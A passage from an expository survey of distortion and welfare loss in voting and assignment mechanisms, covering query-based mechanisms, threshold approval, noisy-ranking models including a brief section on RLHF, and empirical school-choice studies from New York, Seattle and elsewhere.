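*A Few Queries Go a Long Way*, a 2020 paper, extended this approach to assignment, but its mechanisms also needed a number of questions that grew with log n. Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Roll the Dice, Ask Twice*, found that two are enough for a distortion of order √n. For 100 people and 100 items, their mechanism has four steps:

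1. Ask each person for their value for their favourite item.
2. Pretend that there are ten copies of each item, and let people pick one each in a fixed order.
3. Ask each person for their value for the item they picked.
4. Treat all other values as zero, and choose the real assignment with the highest total value.

Let W be that total. To bound the welfare of the best possible assignment, we can divide people into three groups according to the item they get in it:

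- Some people were asked about that item. Their values for these items add up to at most W, since the mechanism could have chosen the same assignments.
- Some picked an item they like at least as much. At most ten people picked any one item, so giving each item to whoever values it most among them would keep at least a tenth of the group's total value. This group contributes at most 10W.
- The rest would have preferred the item from the best assignment, but all ten copies had gone. Each of them therefore accounts for ten earlier picks of a different item, and there are only 100 picks, so this group has at most ten people. Nobody's favourite is worth more than W, so the group contributes at most 10W.

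The distortion is therefore at most 1 + 2√n, which is 21 when n = 100. Random serial dictatorship has a similar guarantee, but it requires normalised utilities and a lottery, which this mechanism does not.

*Every Bit Helps* (Ebadian and Shah, 2025) generalises the method to any number of questions. If each of n people answers λ questions, the distortion is at most λ × n^(1/λ). For three questions and 1,000 people, the imaginary picking rounds use 1,000, 100 and 10 copies of each item. In each round after the first, the people who gave the highest values in the previous round pick first, so if someone misses an item she wants, everyone who took a copy in that round had given a value at least as high as hers in the previous one.

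With 1,000 people, the guarantee is about 63 for two questions, 30 for three and 22 for four. No deterministic mechanism with a constant number of questions can achieve a lower order of growth. Asking more questions soon stops improving this mechanism's guarantee, which never falls below order log n. Achieving constant distortion requires at least order log n questions, and the best known method uses order (log n)².

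Fewer questions can be enough when the outcome has to be stable. In a market where both sides have preferences, a stable matching can reach a distortion of 2 with one question per person, according to *The Distortion of Stable Matching* (2026). Getting the distortion close to 1 can take a number of questions proportional to n.

### Two questions per voter in elections

The same idea works for voting, with a committee in place of the copies. Each voter first reports her value for her favourite alternative. The rule then selects a committee of √m alternatives that represents the voters well, and each voter reports her value for her favourite member. Amanatidis and colleagues proved that this gives a distortion of order √m when there are at least about as many alternatives as voters. Ebadian and Shah extended the result to large electorates and to more questions. With λ questions per voter,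 their bound is of order m^(1/λ), or n^(1/λ) if there are fewer voters than alternatives. This is again the best possible order when λ is constant and there are enough voters.

The constants are much worse than for assignment. Because some preference profiles have no stable committee, the rule uses an approximately stable one, in which the voters who prefer an outsider to the whole committee may hold up to about 32 times the weight that stability allows. Repeating the argument for assignment with this factor gives a guarantee of about 33√m. Asking each voter about her top two alternatives guarantees about m/2, which is lower when there are fewer than about 4,400 alternatives. The two-question result therefore mainly establishes how the guarantee grows with m.

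The version of the bound that depends on n also applies to assigning n items to n people, if we treat each possible assignment as one alternative in an election. There are n! alternatives but only n voters, so the distortion is still of order n^(1/λ). This holds even if people care about what others receive, which most assignment mechanisms ignore. However, the approach is hard to use because everyone would have to rank all n! assignments.

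*On the Distortion of Committee Election with 1-Euclidean Preferences* (Fotakis, Gourvès and Patsilinakos, 2025) studies the election of committees of at least three members under metric costs, with voters and candidates on a line. For a committee of k members, any deterministic rule that asks at most k − 3 questions about distances has unbounded distortion. Asking on the order of k questions reduces the distortion to order n, and asking on the order of k log n questions makes it constant.

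### Approving everything above a threshold

Ranking 100 options is a lot of work, and voters can provide useful information without doing it. In a threshold approval ballot, each voter marks every option whose value to her is above a given level. With several thresholds, she sorts the options into bands by value.

In *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting* (October 2026), Latifian, Nilipour and Voudouris analysed this ballot for electing committees under unit-sum utilities. Their deterministic rule uses t thresholds, each lower than the last by the same factor, down to 1/(2m), where m is the number of candidates. For each voter, it scores every candidate at the lowest value in the band where the voter placed them, then elects the committee with the highest total score. With 100 candidates and two thresholds, voters mark which candidates are worth at least 7 per cent of their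 total utility and which at least 0.5 per cent.

The distortion is at most 2(2m)^(1/t). Values in the bottom band are below 1/(2m), so they make up less than half of each voter's total, and the bands determine the rest to within a factor of (2m)^(1/t).

Their randomised rule elects the committee with the highest total half of the time, and a random committee otherwise. As in the Stable Lottery Rule, choosing a random committee half of the time covers the small values that choosing by highest total misses, so the thresholds can be higher. With one threshold, voters approve every candidate worth at least 10 per cent of their total.

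| Thresholds (100 candidates, one winner) | Deterministic rule | Randomised rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 20 |
| 2 | 28 | 9.3 |
| 3 | 12 | 6.3 |

For comparison, no deterministic rule that uses full rankings can get below 4,901. A single approval ballot therefore gives a far better guarantee than a complete ranking, if voters can judge what counts as 0.5 per cent of their total utility. The bounds are of the best possible order when electing one winner or a committee of constant size.

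They also hold for larger committees and for many ways of valuing a committee, such as adding up a voter's values for all the members or counting only her favourite member. If the committee includes a large share of the candidates, the random half of the rule is enough on its own to keep distortion low. When 50 of 100 candidates are chosen, the randomised rule's distortion is at most 4, however many thresholds it uses.

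Giving each voter her own random threshold can remove almost all of the loss in very large electorates. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a voter who values a at 0.3 approves a with probability 0.3, so the expected number of approvals equals the social welfare of a. Amanatidis and colleagues describe a 2018 rule of this kind, by Umang Bhaskar and co-authors, with distortion that approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. This guarantee requires many more voters than alternatives.

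### Marking strong preferences

An even simpler addition is to have voters mark which preferences in their rankings are strong. In the earlier two-voter election with metric costs, deterministic rules could not get distortion below 3 because the rankings did not show that one voter was at a and the other was halfway between a and b. Suppose voters mark a preference as strong if the other candidate is at least 2.41 times as far away. The voter at a marks hers and the voter in the middle doesn't, so the rule can elect a.

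Some loss remains when both voters give the same answer. If both preferences are strong, voter 2 may be at b while voter 1's preference barely qualifies as strong. If both are weak, voter 1 may be indifferent while voter 2's preference falls just short of strong. A higher threshold reduces the first loss and increases the second. The two losses are equal when the threshold is 1 + √2, or about 2.41, and the worst ratio is then 2√2 − 1, or about 1.83. One extra mark per voter removes more than half of the worst ratio's excess over 1.

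In 2019, Ben Abramowitz and co-authors introduced a form of metric voting in which voters also say whether each preference is strong or weak. Many people find this easier than giving a number, but the bound relies on everyone using the same threshold for "strong". Someone who calls all her preferences strong will get more influence than the calculation is meant to give her.

### Known locations and known features

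A city usually knows where its schools are, even if it doesn't know how far each family would have to travel. With the families' rankings and the schools' locations, the best possible distortion for assignment is 3. Gkatzelis, Karimi and colleagues (2026) studied what approvals can add in *Metric Facility Assignment with Partial Information*. In their model, each family lists every school at most α times as far away as its nearest one.

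Their first mechanism uses these lists and the distances between schools, but no rankings. It treats a family as if it lived at all its approved schools at once, so its distance to any other school is measured from the nearest approved one. It then finds the assignment with the lowest total distance on this basis. There are two cases for each family:

- If its school in the best assignment is on its list, it adds at most α times the distance to that school.
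- If that school is not on its list, it adds at most 2 + 1/α times that distance.

Setting α to 1 + √2 makes both factors about 2.41. This is the distortion in any metric space, and no deterministic mechanism with the same information can achieve a lower one. With only the lists or only the locations, the distortion would be unbounded. If all the schools are on a line and families also submit rankings, the lowest possible distortion falls to 2, or to 1.83 when there are only two schools.

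Known features can help in voting. Suppose 10,000 films differ only in ten features, such as how much comedy or action they contain. A voter gives each feature a weight, and her utility for a film is the weighted sum of its features. The rule can use the films' features but not the voters' weights. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2026) assumes that weights and features are non-negative and add up to 1, and that the films are varied enough to reflect any voter's tastes. The distortion then depends on the number of features, d, and not on the number of films. The best lottery has a distortion of order √d.

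A deterministic rule shortlists the film with the most of each feature, then uses plurality on the shortlist. Each voter gives at least one feature a weight of 1/d or more, and the shortlisted film for that feature contains at least 1/d of it, so every voter values some shortlisted film at 1/d² or more. The shortlist has at most d films, so the winner gets at least 1/d of the first places, and the distortion is at most d³. With ten features, this bound is 1,000, whereas the m² bound for plurality with 10,000 films is 100 million. Adding near-copies of a film doesn't affect the d³ bound, but it would raise any bound that depends on m. If the rule has no access to the features, a lottery can still achieve distortion of order d.

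*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proves that a planner who can also choose which options to compare, and can sample enough voters, needs only one comparison from each voter to find an option with close to the highest welfare. The planner shows each voter two options that differ in a random combination of features, and the voter's choice gives a rough indication of what she cares about. The planner then subtracts the rejected option's features from the chosen option's. Averaging these differences over many voters cancels out the randomness and leaves a result proportional to the average weights voters place on the features, which are all the planner needs to know about the voters to compare options by welfare.

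One comparison per voter doesn't reveal how much voters disagree, so it can't help a planner who also wants to limit inequality. Two comparisons per voter do reveal this, and so does one comparison if the voter also says whether her preference is strong. These results require options that differ in every possible combination of features, and each voter's weights must have the same overall length. Fixing the length is another way of normalising utilities, so it doesn't avoid the problem of comparing utilities between people.

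### What noisy rankings reveal

The results so far assume that voters always rank the option they value more first, however small the difference. In practice, voters may sometimes choose the option they value less, and they are more likely to do so when they are nearly indifferent. How often each option is chosen therefore gives some information about how strongly voters prefer it. In an ideal case that Caragiannis and Procaccia studied in 2011, each voter names one option with probability equal to her utility for it, so the expected number of votes for an option equals its social welfare.

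A more realistic model is the Plackett–Luce model. A voter builds her ranking from the top, and her chance of choosing an option next is proportional to e^(βu), where u is her utility for it. For any two options, this gives

probability of ranking a above b = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(u(a) − u(b)))).

The parameter β measures how reliably rankings follow utilities. At β = 0 every ranking is random, and as β grows the rankings become exact. Suppose 1,000 voters choose between a and b, and β is 2:

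| | Value for a | Value for b | Chance of ranking a first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 voters | 0.55 | 0.45 | 55% |
| 400 voters | 0 | 1 | 12% |

If rankings were exact, a would win by 600 votes to 400, although its welfare is 330 and b's is 670. With noise, b wins easily, by about 622 votes to 378, because the votes of the 600 who prefer a nearly cancel out, while the other 400 mostly agree. b remains the likely winner until β reaches about 16, when the 600 vote for a reliably enough to outvote the other 400.

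Noise reveals intensity only imperfectly, because the probability that a voter chooses her preferred option levels off as her utility gap grows. At β = 5, a voter with a gap of 0.1 chooses her preferred option 62 per cent of the time, and one with a gap of 1 does so 99 per cent of the time. About four voters with the smaller gap therefore offset one with the larger gap, although it would take ten to match her stake. The problem is worst when a small minority strongly prefers one option and everyone else slightly prefers the other.

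*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, February 2026) gives bounds for this model. The bounds apply to any utilities between 0 and 1 and to electorates so large that chance no longer affects the vote shares. In the table, c stands for (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)), which is close to 1 unless β is small.

| Rule | Distortion | With β = 5 and 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|
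| Maximal lotteries | βc/2 | 2.5 |
| Borda and Copeland | at most βc | at most 5.1 |
| Plurality Veto | at least β × ln(m)/6 | at least 3.8 |
| Plurality | at least about half the smaller of e^β and m, minus 1 | at least about 49 |
| Random dictatorship | at least about m | at least about 100 |

Borda and Copeland have unbounded distortion when rankings are exact and utilities are unit-sum, but here their distortion doesn't depend on the number of candidates. Rules that use only first choices do badly. Suppose every voter values x very slightly and nobody values the other 99 candidates at all. First choices are then almost random, and random dictatorship elects x only about 1 time in 100. Borda uses every comparison, so it detects x's small lead in a large enough electorate. The evidence against Plurality Veto is weaker, because the lower bound on its distortion exceeds the upper bound on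 Borda's only with more than about 400 candidates.

These results depend on voters being equally noisy. In the formula, doubling a voter's β has the same effect as doubling all her utilities, so the more carefully she fills in her ballot, the stronger her preferences appear. The bounds also give little information about small, very noisy elections. At β = 0.1, voters who all value b at 1 and a at 0 still choose a in 47.5 per cent of cases, so a committee of nine would often elect it.

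*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) applies the same measure to training language models on human comparisons. People choose between pairs of model outputs, and developers adjust the model to produce what people prefer while keeping it close to its original version. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a single set of scores to everyone's choices, as if one person had made them all. Without the closeness limit, this is equivalent to the Borda rule, and its distortion is at least about β for large β and at most of order β². With the limit, the distortion can grow exponentially in β, because the scores can be inaccurate for outputs that people rarely compare. It can be unbounded if the two outputs in a pair are not selected independently. Direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate scoring step, has the same distortion as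 RLHF in the paper's model. Nash learning from human feedback, which corresponds to maximal lotteries, keeps the distortion at βc/2 with or without the limit, and no method can guarantee less if each person makes only one comparison. Alipour and Goyal have since lowered the upper bound for RLHF without the limit from order β² to βc, but their result does not change the bounds with the limit.

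## How large the loss is in typical and real cases

Plurality's distortion of 5,001 with 100 alternatives describes only the worst case. Researchers have studied the usual loss from rankings by averaging welfare over an assumed distribution of utilities, working out what happens as a market grows, and estimating real people's utilities from data. The losses they find are mostly small, but each method needs assumptions about utilities that the worst-case bounds don't need.

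### Elections with random utilities

Weber (1978), in *Comparison of Public Choice Systems*, compared voting rules by their effectiveness. This is the expected welfare a rule adds over a candidate drawn at random, as a share of what the best candidate would add. Weber assumed that each voter's utility for each candidate is an independent draw, uniform between 0 and 1, and that the electorate is very large. endolith, in *Some quotes from Weber (1978)*, transcribes the results:

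| Candidates | Plurality | Voting for half the candidates | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 3 | 75% | 75% | 87% |
| 5 | 65% | 79% | 91% |
| 10 | 50% | 83% | 95% |
| Very many | 0% | 87% | 100% |

With m candidates, the formulas behind the table are √(3m)/(m + 1) for plurality and √(m/(m + 1)) for Borda. Each is the correlation between the points a voter gives a candidate and her utility for that candidate, measured relative to her own average. With two candidates, all reasonable rules are the same and lose 18 per cent, because a vote for candidate a is the same whether the voter prefers a by 0.01 or by 0.9.

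Borda's loss disappears with many candidates because, when values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a candidate's rank is enough to estimate its value closely. If a voter ranks 1,000 candidates, the one in 300th place is almost certainly worth about 0.7 to her.

Losses look much larger when measured by effectiveness than by distortion. With 10,000 voters and five candidates, a random candidate has an expected welfare of 5,000, the best has about 5,034 and the plurality winner about 5,022. Plurality misses about a third of the possible gain, yet the ratio of the best welfare to the winner's is only 1.002. Voters' independent tastes cancel out in a large electorate, so all the candidates are almost equally good.

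Merrill (1984) simulated seven rules, using both random utilities and a spatial model with voters and candidates drawn from normal distributions. Borda did well, as did Black's rule, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise, and Coombs's rule, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the most last places. Plurality did badly, and approval voting, plurality with a runoff and ranked-choice voting were mostly in between.

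The independence assumption is hard to defend. Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015) point out in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules* that it implies nearly equal vote shares for candidates in large plurality elections, which does not happen. They generated three-candidate elections in six ways, two of them based on survey data, and tested 54 rules on each. Most rules elected the candidate with the highest welfare about equally often. The few that did poorly included random dictatorship, plurality and anti-plurality, which elects the candidate with the fewest last-place rankings.

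Merrill and Tideman (1991), in *The relative efficiency of approval and Condorcet voting procedures*, used "feeling thermometer" scores that Americans gave presidential candidates in surveys from 1972 to 1984. Approval voting and rules that elect Condorcet winners produced very similar average welfare, and plurality produced significantly less. These comparisons assume that a degree on the thermometer is worth the same to everyone and, for plurality and ranked ballots, that people vote sincerely. Within those limits, they suggest that most of the avoidable loss comes from counting only one place in each voter's ranking, and that rules using the whole ranking leave little room for improvement.

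### The best scoring rule for a known distribution

Apesteguia, Ballester and Ferrer (2011), in *On the Justice of Decision Rules*, worked out which ordinal rule maximises expected welfare when every utility is an independent draw from the same known distribution. It is always a scoring rule, and the points for each position are the expected utility of an alternative in that position. An alternative's total points therefore equal its expected welfare given the ballots, so the alternative with the most points has the highest expected welfare.

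With three alternatives, we can set first place at 1 point and last place at 0. The best number of points for second place then depends on the distribution:

| Distribution of utilities | Points for second place |
|---|---|
| Exponential (low values are common) | 0.33 |
| Uniform | 0.50 |
| Density proportional to the value (high values are common) | 0.57 |

The Borda count is the best rule when values are drawn from a uniform distribution. If most alternatives are poor, a voter's favourite tends to stand out from the other two, so the best rule moves towards plurality. If most are good, the last choice stands out, and the best rule moves towards counting only last places.

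Borda has unbounded distortion under unit-sum utilities because it can elect an alternative that nobody values. If utilities are independent and uniform, this almost never happens in a large electorate, so the designer does not need a lottery to guard against it. A designer who is unsure of the distribution has more reason to care about the worst case.

### When intensities nearly double welfare

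In these models, the designer expects every voter to have the same amount at stake. *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society* (Azrieli, Jain and Kim, 2025) studies the case where some voters usually have more at stake but the rule must still treat everyone alike. In its main example, three people vote on a reform, and keeping the status quo is worth 0 to each. Two of them almost always either gain 10 or lose 100 from the reform, with equal probability. The third almost always gains or loses 1.

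The best ordinal rule requires unanimity, because when only two people are in favour, there is nearly a 2/3 chance that the third would lose 100. Under this rule, the reform passes about one time in eight and gives a welfare of 21, so expected welfare is about 21/8, or 2.6.

A cardinal rule can also pass the reform when two people report 10 and the other reports −1. This happens about one time in eight and gives a welfare of 19, which raises expected welfare to about 5. The ratio is 1.9, and other values bring it arbitrarily close to 2. With more voters, it can exceed 2.

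The rule also passes the reform if all three people report −100, so that the third person has no incentive to report −100 falsely to block it. A false report of −100 blocks the reform when both others would gain from it, but causes it to pass when both would lose. Each of these cases has a probability of 1/4, so her chance of getting the reform is 1/4 whatever she reports. A similar clause for reports of 1, 1 and −100 balances the incentives of the other two.

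This only works if everyone knows the probabilities and expects the others to be honest. If honesty had to be each voter's best strategy whatever the others reported, intensities could not help. They also cannot help with two voters, or when all voters' values come from the same distribution. If the rule could give particular voters extra votes, a weighted majority would do best, and it needs no intensities. The example is good evidence that cardinal voting can matter with two alternatives, but the rule depends too heavily on these conditions to be used in practice.

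### When every efficient assignment is nearly optimal

For assignment, random serial dictatorship has a worst-case distortion of order √n. Che and Tercieux (2018), in *Payoff equivalence of efficient mechanisms in large matching markets*, prove that in a certain kind of large market the ratio approaches 1. Their main assumptions are:

- A person's utility for an item depends on the item's quality, which everyone agrees on, and on her personal taste for it.
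- Tastes are independent random draws from a bounded range, one for each person and item.
- The same formula turns quality and taste into utility for everyone.
- The number of kinds of item grows with the number of people, so there are few copies of each kind.

As the market grows, every Pareto efficient mechanism gives nearly everyone an item for which their personal taste is close to the maximum, so total welfare approaches the highest possible level. This is true even of a serial dictatorship with the picking order that minimises welfare. The order determines who gets the high-quality items but hardly affects total welfare.

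The proof uses the fact that every Pareto efficient assignment results from some picking order. Suppose all items have the same quality and tastes run from 0 to 1. Take the last 1 per cent of items picked, and call an earlier picker disappointed if her taste for her own item is below 0.99. She cannot have a taste above 0.99 for any of the last items, because they were all still available when she picked. Each taste has a 1 per cent chance of being above 0.99, so a large market is extremely unlikely to contain a sizeable group of people and a sizeable group of items with no taste above 0.99 between them. The last items are a sizeable group, so the disappointed people must be few. The argument covers all picking orders at once, including those that depend on people's preferences.

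The three-person example in which everyone ranks a, b, c has too few people for the theorem, but adding more of the same people would not remove the loss. Suppose there are 3,000 students and three schools with 1,000 seats each. All the students value a at 1 and c at 0, while 1,000 of them value b at 0.8 and the rest value it at 0.2. Every assignment that fills the seats is Pareto efficient, but welfare ranges from 1,200, if all the seats at b go to students who value it at 0.2, to 1,800, if they all go to students who value it at 0.8. The theorem's assumption about kinds of item fails, since there are still only three. With hundreds of schools of similar quality to b, students who care little for b could find one they like better.

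The size of the loss also depends on whether people have equal stakes. In another of Che and Tercieux's examples, half of the items are of high quality, which adds 1 to the utility of half of the people and nothing to that of the others. Average welfare approaches 1.5 if the people who benefit from quality pick first, but only 1 if they pick last.

The convergence is fast in simulations. With 20 schools of 100 seats each, the best and worst of 100 random picking orders differed by less than 1.5 per cent of the maximum welfare. Che and Tercieux also used New York's applications for 2009–10, where the best and worst orders gave about 37,670 and 37,630 students their first choice. Deferred acceptance, which is not Pareto efficient for students, gave about 35,200 their first choice, though it left fewer unassigned. These data contain only rankings, so they cannot be used to measure the kind of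 loss in the example with 3,000 students, where seats did not go to the students who valued them most.

### The two standard assignment rules compared

Probabilistic serial is rarely better for everyone than random serial dictatorship, even though it is ordinally efficient and random serial dictatorship usually is not. Hosseini, Larson and Cohen (2017), in *Investigating the Characteristics of One-Sided Matching Mechanisms*, compared the two on every preference profile for small numbers of people and items, and on random samples of profiles for some larger numbers. The share of profiles in which probabilistic serial is better for everyone shrinks towards zero as these numbers grow, especially when there are at least as many items as people. This is compatible with Manea's result that some other lottery usually improves on random serial dictatorship for everyone, because probabilistic serial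 rarely selects that lottery.

In a three-person example from the same paper, either random serial dictatorship or probabilistic serial can have higher welfare, depending on how much people value each choice. Person 1 ranks the items a, c, b, person 2 ranks them a, b, c, and person 3 ranks them b, a, c. Compared with random serial dictatorship, probabilistic serial moves a probability of 1/12 from person 2's last choice to her second, and the same amount from person 3's first choice to his last. If everyone values their first, second and last choices at 10, 9 and 1, person 2 gains 8/12 and person 3 loses 9/12, so random serial dictatorship has higher welfare. If person 3's values are instead 10, 6 and 4, he loses only 6/12, so probabilistic serial has higher welfare.

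In the simulations, the two rules produced similar welfare when people were risk-averse, but people could almost always manipulate probabilistic serial. Random serial dictatorship therefore seems the safer choice in ordinary cases.

Both rules leave some of the information in the rankings unused. Featherstone (2011), in *A rank-based refinement of ordinal efficiency*, gives an example with five people whose top two choices are as follows:

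| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | a | a | b | c | d |
| Second choice | e | b | c | d | e |

If person 1 gets a, the other four may all get their second choices, whereas if person 1 gets e, they can all get their first. Both assignments are ordinally efficient, but most planners would prefer the second. A rank-efficient mechanism gives points for each rank and chooses the assignment with the most points. In data from Harvard Business School, where students ranked 11 countries for overseas programmes, such a mechanism could give over 15 per cent more students their first or second choice than random serial dictatorship. This result assumes that students rank honestly, but no rank-efficient mechanism ensures that honesty is always their best strategy. It also assumes that a first choice is worth the same to everyone.

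### The argument over the Boston mechanism

Under the Boston mechanism, ranking a popular school first is risky because a student who is rejected may find her second choice already full. Students who care less about the popular school therefore have a reason to rank another school first. Atila Abdulkadiroğlu, Yeon-Koo Che and Yosuke Yasuda argued in 2011 that this lets students show through their rankings how strongly they prefer a school. Che and colleagues review the argument and the objections to it.

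The theorem assumes that all students rank the schools in the same order, that schools have no priorities, and that students' values for the schools are private draws from one distribution. Deferred acceptance then gives every student the same lottery over schools. In any equilibrium of the Boston mechanism where students with the same values behave alike, a student could ignore her own values, draw a random set from the distribution, and apply as a student with those values would. This would give her the average student's chance at each school, which is the same as her chance under deferred acceptance. Her equilibrium choice must be at least as good for her, so no student expects to do worse under the Boston mechanism.

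Priorities weaken this result. Troyan (2012), in *Comparing school choice mechanisms by interim and ex-ante welfare*, shows that some students who already know their priorities and values can then expect to do worse under the Boston mechanism. Its advantage returns if we calculate expected utility before students learn their priorities and values.

The main objection is that the mechanism rewards students for guessing well. A student who ranks schools honestly can lose her second choice to someone who ranked it first for strategic reasons. Kapor, Neilson and Zimmerman, in *Heterogeneous Beliefs and School Choice Mechanisms*, surveyed families in a system that rewarded strategic ranking and found that the families' beliefs about admission chances were often wrong. They estimated that switching to deferred acceptance would raise welfare given those errors, but would have reached the opposite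 conclusion if they had assumed accurate beliefs.

Estimates from other places disagree. *Structural Estimation of a Model of School Choices*, by Calsamiglia, Fu and Güell, found that replacing the Boston mechanism with deferred acceptance in Barcelona would reduce average welfare by the equivalent of 1,020 euros. Replacing it with top trading cycles, a Pareto efficient mechanism in which students trade their priorities, would increase average welfare by 460 euros. De Haan and colleagues found that deferred acceptance gave higher welfare in Amsterdam, and that disadvantaged students would gain most from the change. *A Welfare Comparison of School Choice Mechanisms* (2018), which used survey and admissions data from China, also found higher welfare under deferred acceptance than under the "parallel" mechanism that has been replacing the Boston mechanism there.

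Assuming that students report honestly under every mechanism, Mennle and Seuken (2014) found with data from Mexico City that welfare was highest under the Boston mechanism and lowest under deferred acceptance. *Asymptotic welfare performance of Boston assignment algorithms* (2022) makes the same assumption for large markets with one seat per school and random preferences, and finds that the Boston mechanism has only a small advantage over serial dictatorship. Neither result tests the argument about signalling, because honest students do not signal. The Boston mechanism does well in these comparisons because it gives priority to first choices.

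The evidence suggests that strategic rankings can carry information about the intensity of preferences, but not that families use them well enough for a city to rely on that information. Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda later proposed adding this information to deferred acceptance through the named-school mechanism. That mechanism achieved almost no gain in the baseline version of the laboratory experiment described earlier.

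### Estimates from New York and Seattle

*The Welfare Effects of Coordinated Assignment* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Agarwal and Pathak, 2017) estimates New York students' utilities and compares the city's system, deferred acceptance, with sending every student to a neighbourhood school and with the assignment that maximises total utility. Deferred acceptance achieves 80 per cent of the possible gain over neighbourhood assignment. Better mechanisms of any kind, including ordinal ones, could add at most the remaining 20 per cent.

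In *Measuring the Welfare Gains from Cardinal-Preference Mechanisms in School Choice*, Eraslan, Fox and He (2026) isolated the value of cardinal information by comparing cardinal mechanisms with probabilistic serial. They used data on 898 students and 11 high schools in Seattle, where the assignment rule gave students reasons to rank schools strategically. A student choosing which list to submit is then choosing between lotteries over schools. Suppose one list would give her a 90 per cent chance of school b, another would give her a 40 per cent chance of school a, and she would otherwise get her worst school. If she submits the first, b must be worth at least 44 per cent as much to her as a, on a scale where her worst school is 0. In an earlier version of the study, Eraslan, Fox and colleagues (2022) describe finding all the utilities that would make each student's list her best choice, then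 drawing from that set at random.

The gains are on a scale from 0 for a student's worst school to 1 for her best:

| What the cardinal mechanism must satisfy | Mean gain over probabilistic serial |
|---|---|
| School capacities only | 0.053 |
| Also, no student prefers another's lottery | about 0.042 |
| Also, equal budgets and common prices (the pseudo-market) | 0.002 |

For the average student, a gain of 0.053 is equivalent to moving 5.3 percentage points of probability from her worst school to her best. Even if average utility under probabilistic serial were only 0.5, the best welfare would be just 1.11 times as high. The first row is also an upper limit, because a mechanism that only maximises reported welfare gives students a reason to exaggerate.

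Each row adds a restriction to those above it, so the gain can only stay the same or fall. Ruling out envy removes about a fifth of the gain, and requiring equal budgets and common prices removes nearly all of the rest. Cardinal information is therefore useful in Seattle even under a strict fairness condition, but the best-known cardinal mechanism makes little use of it.

The two fairness conditions differ in the choices they allow. In a pseudo-market, a student can buy any combination of chances that costs no more than her budget. A planner who only has to avoid envy can let everyone choose from a limited menu of lotteries. The planner can steer seats towards students with more to gain by leaving out some combinations that a pseudo-market would allow. *Targeting Without Transfers* (2026) shows in theory how mixed bundles can help when the strength of people's relative preferences is related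 to how much they value the items overall. Fisher (2018), in *Efficient Random Assignment with Cardinal and Ordinal Preferences*, proves that pseudo-markets can fall short of maximum total utility even when everyone reports their preferences honestly.

The exact figures are less certain than the pattern. The pseudo-market figure comes from the best equilibria the researchers found, and better ones may exist. In the 2022 version, which used 964 students, the three gains were 0.077, 0.045 and 0.016. The pseudo-market's share of the possible gain was therefore 21 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent in the later version. Random serial dictatorship also did slightly better than probabilistic serial in the 2022 version. The method used to infer utilities assumes that families knew their admission chances, and the survey by Kapor and colleagues gives good reason to doubt this.
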